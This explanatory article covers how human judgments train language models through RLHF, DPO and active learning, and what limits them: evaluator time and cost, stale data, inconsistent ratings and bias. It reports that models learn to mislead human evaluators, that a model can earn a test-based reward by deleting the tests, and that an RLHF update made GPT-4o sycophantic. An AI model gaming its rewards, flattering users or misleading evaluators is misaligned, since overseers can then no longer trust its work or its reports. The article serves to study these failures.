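# Bottlenecks and evaluator bias in human feedback for language models

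## How a person's judgment becomes a training signal

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's answers, such as which of two replies is better or whether a summary leaves out something important. Developers use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

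Evaluators, the people who judge a model's answers, may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users. Their judgments are slow and costly to collect, and reflect the evaluators' habits, such as a liking for long or confident answers. Evaluator bias is a systematic preference for some feature of an answer beyond what it contributes to quality, and training can pass that bias on to the model.

Pretraining alone teaches a model to continue text, not to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used human judgments to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. Evaluators then ranked the model's own answers to other prompts. Finally, the researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings and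 trained the language model against it. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### One comparison

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had earlier used the method on a narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts.

A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow and asks for tips. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and the weather is too poor for swimming. One model's summary describes him as going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asking what to bring. Another model's summary mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous. An evaluator reads the post and both summaries, then has to pick the summary that would better convey the post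 to someone who cannot see it. Suppose she picks the second.

Her choice becomes a preference pair, which consists of the prompt (here the post), the two answers, and a mark showing which one she preferred. It doesn't record her reason, which may have been the words "first ever", the friendlier tone, or the extra detail. The mark also doesn't mean that the summary is good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

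The reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that could already write summaries, adding a final layer that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

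$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose 73 evaluators in 100 would choose the second summary. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the second summary's score should be one point higher. A gap of two points corresponds to 88%.

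The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change the prediction. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of 0.

Training uses tens of thousands of single choices, so it doesn't require asking 100 evaluators about each pair. It adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when one point lower. Over many pairs, the scores approach the values that best reproduce the pattern of choices.

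The evaluators whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of evaluators in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of evaluators outside it with 69.6%. The models' scores therefore carry over fairly well to new people, at least to those hired by the same company for the same job.

The formula assumes that each answer has a place on one scale of quality. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert objects that preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions that a single number merges. He also grants that a single number is useful because it gives the next stage something to maximize.

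### From scores to a trained model

That next stage trains the policy, the usual term for the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Evaluators take no part in this stage; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the evaluators' judgments reached the policy only through the reward model.

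In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the policy writes to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

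Stiennon and colleagues penalize the policy for drifting from the supervised model, both to stop it from collapsing into one kind of answer and to keep its output close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained. When they let policies drift too far, evaluators liked the summaries less and less while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high. Developers also want on-policy data, meaning judgments of answers from the model in training or a close relative, because they are concerned about unfamiliar text.

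The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take the two beach summaries, one point apart, and suppose that the starting model was equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the trained policy favours the second by 2.7 to 1, the same 73% as among the evaluators. With β at 0.1 it favours the second by about 22,000 to 1. A moderate majority among evaluators has become near-certainty in the model, which is how a small bias can grow. The strength of this push toward high-scoring answers is called optimization pressure. (Notation varies: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the penalty a weight of 1/β, so in their formulas a larger β means more pressure.)

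Two other procedures use the same preference pairs but are simpler. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. For each prompt, the model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimization pressure.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead drops the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed that the formula for the best policy can be rearranged to give the reward a policy implies for an answer, based on how much the policy has raised or lowered that answer's probability relative to the starting model. They put this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the policy directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Evaluators' biases then reach the policy without passing through a separate reward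 model, and DPO does nothing to remove them.

### Three kinds of reward

Discussions of RLHF often use "reward" for quantities that can come apart. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three of them:

- The true reward is the quality developers want, such as a correct answer or a working program.
- Human approval is the verdict evaluators actually give, usually alone and against the clock.
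- Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of that verdict, and it is the only one of the three that training maximizes.

Wen and colleagues' programming task shows how much evaluators' approval can differ from correctness. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. Evaluators, who had ten minutes, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, so they used whether a program passed the two easiest tests as a stand-in for predicted approval. This stand-in had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so it predicted approval less well than the two-test check did.

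The beach post shows where errors can enter the training signal. A longer summary might falsely claim that the couple plan to swim. Its true reward would be low, but an evaluator who skims the post may still choose it because it reads well and seems complete. The reward model is trained on many such choices without the evaluators' reasons, so it may learn to reward length itself and score padded summaries higher than even a hurried evaluator would. If it does, the policy learns to pad its summaries.

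Stiennon and colleagues measured an error of the second sort. They had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the people whose choices it was trained on.

The two gaps need different remedies. More preference pairs can bring predicted approval closer to actual approval, but only slowly. In the same work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. More pairs of the same kind don't help when the evaluator misses the swimming.

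### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Comparison is the most common form of feedback. Some interfaces offer five grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight grades and allowed no tie. Training usually reduces these grades to chosen and rejected, which discards the strength of the preference. Evaluators can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs.

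A rating scores one answer, say from 1 to 5. Developers mostly keep ratings as side information or convert them into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. A thumbs up or down gives one bit of information about one answer. Written comments carry the most information because they can include the reason for a judgment, which a preference pair lacks, but they are harder to collect, and Lambert finds that they are rarely used extensively.

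Most of the human data behind the best-known models comes from professional workforces. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Users also contribute by comparing two answers in a chat application or voting on a public comparison site such as Arena. Developers' in-house experts try out models before release, but their impressions may influence the decision to launch without entering the training data.

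These groups can disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that added users' thumbs up and down as an extra reward signal. Small-scale trials suggested users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it, found it noticeably more sycophantic (readier to endorse a user's view even when the view is wrong), and began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the thumbs data had probably contributed.

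### What people still judge in 2026

Much of this work no longer needs a person to judge every answer. For mathematics and code, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the answers. Course notes from Calvin University list the typical checks: comparing the final answer with the known one, running the test suite, and confirming that the model called the right software tool. According to the notes, a model can also earn the reward by deleting the tests, so the score can still differ from the true reward even without a human evaluator.

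Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. Lambert gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the rule and once without it, then records the poem that follows the rule as the chosen answer.

For questions that no program can check, an AI evaluator (a language model that does the judging) often replaces the person, largely because it is cheaper. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that this began with models as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones were too unreliable to supply such data. The publisher Manning, summarizing the book's chapter on synthetic data, describes pipelines in which AI evaluators make most of the judgments and people handle the hard or sensitive cases. The leading laboratories' division of the work is not public, and Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data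 in the latest models is unknown.

People still write many of the prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. They also judge questions that have no right answer to check against, such as which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder.

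## Where the collection of human judgments runs short

Each of these judgments takes a person's time, and the amount depends mainly on what they have to read. Developers also need money, evaluators who know the subject, and answers recent enough that judging them still helps train the model.

### From ten seconds to seven minutes

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed evaluators as they compared two long answers from a small Llama model to a question about a source document, such as a news story or research paper. GPT-4.1 had written the questions to require reasoning or subjective judgment. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. When evaluators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. The researchers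 attribute this small increase to the difficulty of the plain comparison, which already required evaluators to read everything carefully and work out their reasons before choosing.

A shorter task goes much faster. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could imitate individual evaluators, and recorded how long the human evaluators took. The 32 professional annotators compared two replies in a short chat and could also answer "neutral". They took about 57 seconds per judgment on average, with a median of 47 or 48. The researchers limited the chats to three to five turns to keep the task from becoming too tiring.

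Judging a single sentence is faster still. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six crowdworkers to label German TikTok comments, typically about 14 words long. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them with hostility. Each worker was paid for three hours, and together they made 6,650 judgments in the main round, which comes to about ten seconds per judgment.

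The table scales these times up to 100,000 judgments, assuming that evaluators work 40 hours a week without a break and that each item gets one judgment.

| Task | Time per judgment | Hours for 100,000 | Full-time evaluators to finish in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions about a short comment (Hakimi and colleagues) | about 10 s | 280 | 1.2 |
| Two replies in a short chat (He, Qi and colleagues) | 57 s | 1,600 | 6.6 |
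| Two long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 s | 11,600 | 48.5 |

If a developer wants five people to judge each of the long pairs, the 49 evaluators become about 240.

The times are not strictly comparable. He, Qi and colleagues subtracted idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, so someone reading a long passage without touching the mouse could be counted as idle. CH-Wang and colleagues threw out items with extreme times but left ordinary pauses in. This difference may explain some of the sevenfold gap, though the source document and the longer answers probably explain more. Evaluators also take breaks, so the headcounts in the table are somewhat low.

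The time it takes to collect evaluators' reasons depends on when they give them. Highlighting passages while judging added 36 seconds per pair. When He, Qi and colleagues instead had evaluators watch a replay of their own session and talk through their thinking, the commentary took about five minutes, several times as long as the judgment itself.

### Buying judgments from a vendor

Hakimi and colleagues paid £9 an hour, about $12. With fees, 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. At that wage, 100,000 of the seven-minute comparisons would cost about $140,000 before fees.

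Large developers often buy preference data from companies that recruit and manage the evaluators, so they pay for more than wages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a contract at the smaller end of this market that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries.

Getting a contract can be hard, because vendors can organize only so many people and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Newcomers may have to wait. Customers have to book evaluators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone, even if the data would be more useful a month later, because the vendor has already assigned its people to other jobs. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

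Before work starts, the customer and the vendor agree on instructions for the evaluators, often long documents full of corner cases. The first weekly batches are mainly for calibration, and the customer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

A team collecting human judgments for the first time may lack the training pipeline or the tests to turn them into better results. New judgments keep arriving anyway, and in the last weeks of collection the evaluators may be comparing answers from a model that the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

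This account of a secretive market comes from one practitioner, Lambert, who expects the process to become more automated. Outsiders have little to check it against. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also says many newer teams skip human data altogether and use AI evaluators or ready-made reward models.

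### Why judgments go stale

The delivery schedule matters because the model keeps changing while the evaluators work. Suppose the first version of a summarizer often leaves out that the beach trip is the man's first date. Evaluators prefer the summaries that mention it, and training on their choices fixes the omission. Every summary from the second version includes this detail, so the old comparisons are little help in judging which new summary is better. The second version may also have developed a new fault, such as adding advice that the post never asked for, and no evaluator has yet compared a summary with this fault to one without it.

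The reward model then also has to score text unlike the text it learned from. Developers therefore alternate between collecting judgments and training. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection, according to Lambert. For on-policy data, answers from a closely related model are enough, because models in the same family write in similar ways. Judgments often go to waste if a team can't use them in training soon after delivery.

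Example answers that people write go out of date more slowly than comparisons do. Developers train the pretrained model directly on these examples, without comparing two of the model's own attempts.

How much staleness matters is less certain. Lambert cites research in which on-policy pairs worked better than popular datasets that pool answers from many models, but he says the need for on-policy data "is not well documented".

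### Months of training before the first judgment

To qualify, the TikTok workers had to pass a test of 50 comments, and six of the eight recruits did. Cen, Li and colleagues (*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, 2026) needed evaluators for a task in which most people can't say what is wrong with an answer, even when they can see that something is.

The task was to correct detailed descriptions of short videos. A model drafts a description, an expert writes a critique that lists the mistakes and how to fix them, and the model revises the text. The draft and the revision form a preference pair. To judge a draft, the expert must know whether the camera moved forward or the lens only zoomed, and whether "left" means the subject's left or the left of the frame. When the researchers asked untrained crowdworkers to describe videos, they confused these distinctions or lacked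 the words for them. One described a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while the lens zooms in the opposite direction, as a "weird warping effect".

More than 600 people applied, most of them with experience in film, games or design. After exams and trial work, about 20 became caption writers, and about eight of these later became reviewers who check the others' critiques. A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on exams about camera work. (The main text of the paper mentions one month of training, after the entrance exams; the longer figure comes from its account of costs.)

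Cen and colleagues identify this training as the largest single cost of the project and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos. The correcting itself was modest by comparison, at 15 minutes a video, or about 1,000 hours in total. The base pay was $30 for ten videos, or about $12 an hour, close to what the TikTok crowdworkers earned. Annotators received a bonus for accurate work and a deduction for careless work. Most of the expense of using experts therefore came before they had produced any usable data, rather than from their hourly rate.

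Training people once was not enough either. The researchers trained one model on critiques that reviewers had corrected and another on the uncorrected ones. The first model correctly identified which of two descriptions better fitted a video 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the second. The quality of the data therefore depended heavily on the reviewers, who were the smallest group in the project.

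The 1.5 to 3 months apply to this task, not to all expert work. A chemist hired by a vendor to judge chemistry answers already knows the chemistry. But when any task needs knowledge that few people have, money alone can't quickly produce more evaluators.

### When output grows faster than checking

Models write longer and more complicated text than they used to, and evaluators have to read it. In 1,000 hours, evaluators can make about 63,000 comparisons at the speed of the short chats, but only about 8,600 at the speed of the long documents.

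Software companies offer some of the clearest measurements of what happens when there is more output than people can check. Code review, like training feedback, depends on the scarce attention of people who can spot mistakes. But code reviewers decide whether a change may enter a product, and the studies below don't track whether those decisions are used to train a reward model.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go in. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In that time, the share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing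 to about 90%.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after first using the tools, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with continued use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

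Meanwhile, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The additional ones were larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

It's harder to tell whether the lighter reviews did any harm. The rate at which developers undid changes stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging, so the reviews may have been good enough. But these measures count only the faults that somebody found, and they don't show whether the code became harder to understand. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so output and the load on reviewers may have grown more than elsewhere.

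Light review also occurs outside this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at open-source projects and found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

Giving reviewers AI tools has not clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a large volume of reviews. The evidence is correlational, and the interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI because they already have too many reviews.

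### Choosing which pairs to judge

If evaluators can judge only a fraction of the possible pairs, it makes sense to give them the most useful ones. This is a form of active learning, in which a model picks the examples whose labels should improve it most, someone labels them, the model trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built such a system for preference pairs. For each prompt, 30 language models each write an answer. A reward model estimates a score for every answer and how uncertain that score is. The uncertainty comes from several small networks that score the same answer separately. The more their scores differ, the higher the uncertainty. The system selects two of the 30 answers, and a judge picks the better one. After each batch, the reward model trains on all the results so far.

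The important choice is which two answers to select. Take three summaries with estimated scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, each uncertain by 0.3 in either direction. For any two of them, the highest plausible probability that the first beats the second uses the top of the first range and the bottom of the second:

$$\overline{P}(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{high}}(A) - r_{\text{low}}(B)\big)$$

The probability that the first of the two good summaries wins is plausibly between 40% and 69%, so at the low end the second is more likely to win. The probability that the best summary beats the worst is plausibly between 87% and 96%.

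An older method, InfoMax, would send the two good summaries to the judge, because the outcome of that comparison is the least certain. DeltaUCB, one of the two new methods, selects the pair with the highest upper probability, which is the best and the worst summary. The other, DRTS, also favors a wide gap in quality but adds some randomness so that it doesn't keep choosing the same kind of pair. Both new methods rest on the hypothesis that a pair is more useful for training when its two answers differ clearly in quality, even if neither is especially good.

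Pairs with wide gaps worked better. The researchers used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen by different methods, then averaged its scores on four tests covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general preference. With the new methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older methods. On the full set of prompts, the average score started at 0.506 and rose by 0.120 with DeltaUCB, 0.127 with DRTS, 0.046 with random choice and 0.016 with InfoMax.

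Reward models benefited less. They needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Choosing pairs at random worked fairly well, perhaps because a reward model has to score many kinds of answers and so benefits from variety.

An AI evaluator produced all the labels in these experiments, rating answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The method therefore reduced the number of judgments needed from a language model, and people might respond differently. A wide gap should be easier for a person to judge too, but Melikidze and colleagues didn't test that. The method also needs 30 answers for every prompt, so it makes sense only when judging answers costs more than generating them.

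The largest gain in the fine-tuning tests, 0.137, came from pairing an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller Qwen model and assuming, without a judge, that the large model's answer was better. A shortage of judgments may therefore not be the main obstacle to fine-tuning on common tasks. But the same method did badly for reward models, with a gain of 0.100 compared with 0.278 for random pairs.

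The experiments are also relevant to staleness. The answers came from 12 families of models, so most were off-policy for the model being trained, but training on them still improved it a great deal. Melikidze and colleagues did not test purely on-policy pairs for comparison, so how much improvement was lost by using other models' answers remains unknown.

Active learning doesn't always save labels. Hakimi and colleagues tried four active learning methods for selecting TikTok comments, with up to 530 labels, and none was reliably better than random selection, whether the labels came from humans or AI. They had already used a language model to remove comments unrelated to immigration, which may have left few useless ones for active learning to avoid. Sorting single comments is also simpler than choosing between pairs of answers. Still, because this test found no reliable saving with human labels,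 the sixfold reduction in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is weak grounds for planning a smaller human workforce.

### What developers give up

When developers still don't have enough evaluator hours, they can allow less time for each judgment. Wen and colleagues, for example, set a ten-minute limit for checking a program. An evaluator who has seven minutes to judge two long answers to a question about a document has little time to look anything up.

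Developers can also ask only one person about each item. Hakimi and colleagues collected three or six judgments for each of the 1,200 comments in their evaluation set, but only one for each of the 3,800 in their training set. This split makes sense on a small budget, since a mistake in the evaluation set distorts every result measured against it. But if the only evaluator of a training comment misread it, there is no second judgment to reveal the mistake.

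Developers can also save time by choosing material that is quick to judge, as He, Qi and colleagues did by limiting conversations to five turns. From such feedback, developers learn less about long conversations, where a model might contradict something it wrote ten turns earlier.

Users' clicks are the cheapest judgments, costing almost nothing to collect. They are also always up to date because people judge the model they are using. Some developers train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models. Lambert reports that ChatGPT once offered him two answers so similar in content that a choice between them would carry little information. Users also have no duty to check the answers. Someone who asks for help with a contract clause can click thumbs up as soon as the answer appears, long before finding out whether the clause is enforceable.

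## When ratings are inconsistent or carry no opinion

Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong option, do little harm when they can cancel out across evaluators. Systematic errors don't cancel out, because they push many evaluators in the same direction.

Suppose one of two summaries is better, and each of five evaluators independently has a 70% chance of picking it. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them pick it are about 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 evaluators, the majority is right 98% of the time.

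If the worse summary has more persuasive wording, each evaluator's chance of being right might fall to 40%. The chances that exactly three, four or five of five evaluators are right are then 23%, 8% and 1%, so the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single evaluator. With 25 evaluators, the majority is right only 15% of the time.

Most preference pairs get only one judgment, so the reward model averages judgments across many similar pairs. In the example of the two beach summaries, 73% of evaluators prefer the second. If a random fifth of the recorded choices are flipped, that share falls to about 64%. The second summary still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.57.

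Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this weakening by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a public preference dataset. Swapping about 16% of the pairs at random halved the average score gap for a small reward model, while a larger one required 33%. Swapping 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

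Which pairs contained the errors mattered more. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps, the signal was nearly destroyed, but reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Reversing every close pair is a worst case, since evaluators who guess on such pairs still get about half of them right.

### Is there a preference to measure?

Averaging ratings assumes that each evaluator has an opinion but sometimes records it badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

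The researchers place responses on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal. They illustrate it with 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer from the same model clearly different ratings on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | Example, with one person's ratings | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion behind the rating | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
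| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: a misunderstanding or careless reading | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

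To tell these types apart, they propose checking whether an evaluator gives the same answer when the question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with the two responses in the opposite order. A fourth check compares an evaluator's answers to several questions about the same value. None of these checks catches evaluators who understand the question differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still answer consistently.

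The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The researchers found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. By that measure, 136 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, so some of the other differences may be fair reactions to different text. In 44 of those 65 pairs, the replies also came from the same model.

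In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. For three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Ratings differed by more than 30 points 24% of the time for the reactor prompts, but 5% of the time for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs.

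### What the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes the final labels. For each PluriHarms evaluator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. A lower ratio means the person rates prompts within the theme more alike, which the researchers treat as a sign of a stable view. They report that filtering out evaluators with high ratios flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

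The 13-point difference is between the more consistent half of the evaluators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To count flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five evaluators and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% matches the sum of the two counts if there are about 150 prompts; 17 alone would match it only if there were about 91. Some flips might occur however the evaluators were divided, so a comparison with random halves would be useful.

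The ratio also compares ratings of different prompts. Five prompts about self-harm, for example, might range from a question about helping a friend to a request for methods. One evaluator rates them all between 90 and 95, while another gives 10 to the first, 90 to the last and ratings in between to the rest. The second evaluator will tend to have the higher ratio, although she may have read the prompts more closely. The more consistent evaluators also gave higher harm ratings overall, so the filter might remove people who distinguish mild requests from dangerous ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

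### No opinion, or a hard question?

Inconsistency can also come from the question. In the PluriHarms data, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes than between people, and traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the variation. This suggests that some subjects are hard for anyone to judge consistently.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides evidence from text labelling, a different kind of task. Its researchers recruited 165 crowdworkers in the United States and measured the chance that two labels for the same text would differ. This chance was 14 percentage points higher for the texts on which language models agreed least than for those on which they agreed most. It was also 10 points higher for texts that had divided other human annotators than for texts on which they had been unanimous. Much of the disagreement therefore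 came from the texts, since crowdworkers who guessed every time would have disagreed about equally on all of them.

This doesn't rule out non-attitudes. A person may have no opinion precisely because a text is ambiguous, and inconsistent ratings of a polite reply to "Hello" are hard to explain by the difficulty of the question. But Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the types by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and on that basis they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The ratings alone therefore don't establish that the opinion was missing. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases out of 44 don't show how common non-attitudes are in a whole dataset.

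Another of Wu's experiments shows how easily people can defend a choice they didn't make. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers and then explained why. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps. One participant picked an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

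The page showed only one answer, so a participant who had a real preference but remembered the text poorly could also have missed the swap. Some explanations matched the original choice. The result therefore casts more doubt on the explanations than on the choices, which is a problem for developers who use written explanations to check judgments.

### Disagreement worth keeping

If evaluators disagree because they value different things, such as brevity or empathy, filtering or averaging their ratings removes information. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve such disagreement for its own sake ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself). They call it human label variation and distinguish it from errors such as misread instructions.

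Xu and colleagues offer no new data but cite *Diverging preferences* (2025), which found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. They recommend choosing evaluators who reflect the population a model will serve, releasing every evaluator's judgment rather than one combined label, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. When a system must give a single answer, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do when judges disagree.

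Xu and colleagues acknowledge that variation is hard to separate from error in practice. Asking the same people some of the questions again would help. Suppose two evaluators disagree about whether a reply to a grieving user should offer practical advice. If each gives the same answer a month later, they probably have different values, and a majority vote would hide one evaluator's values. If both change their minds, it would be a mistake to treat their first answers as two distinct viewpoints.

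Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. An evaluator who picks the gentler reply in three out of four sessions has a weak preference, and a reward model can learn from it. As a basic check of consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds 5% to the cost.

### When the evaluator's state affects the choice

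An evaluator may also choose differently when distressed or tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people under sustained strain come to prefer replies that comfort and validate the user over replies that move on to advice. The strain might come from prompts that describe abuse or suicide, or from other work such as content moderation.

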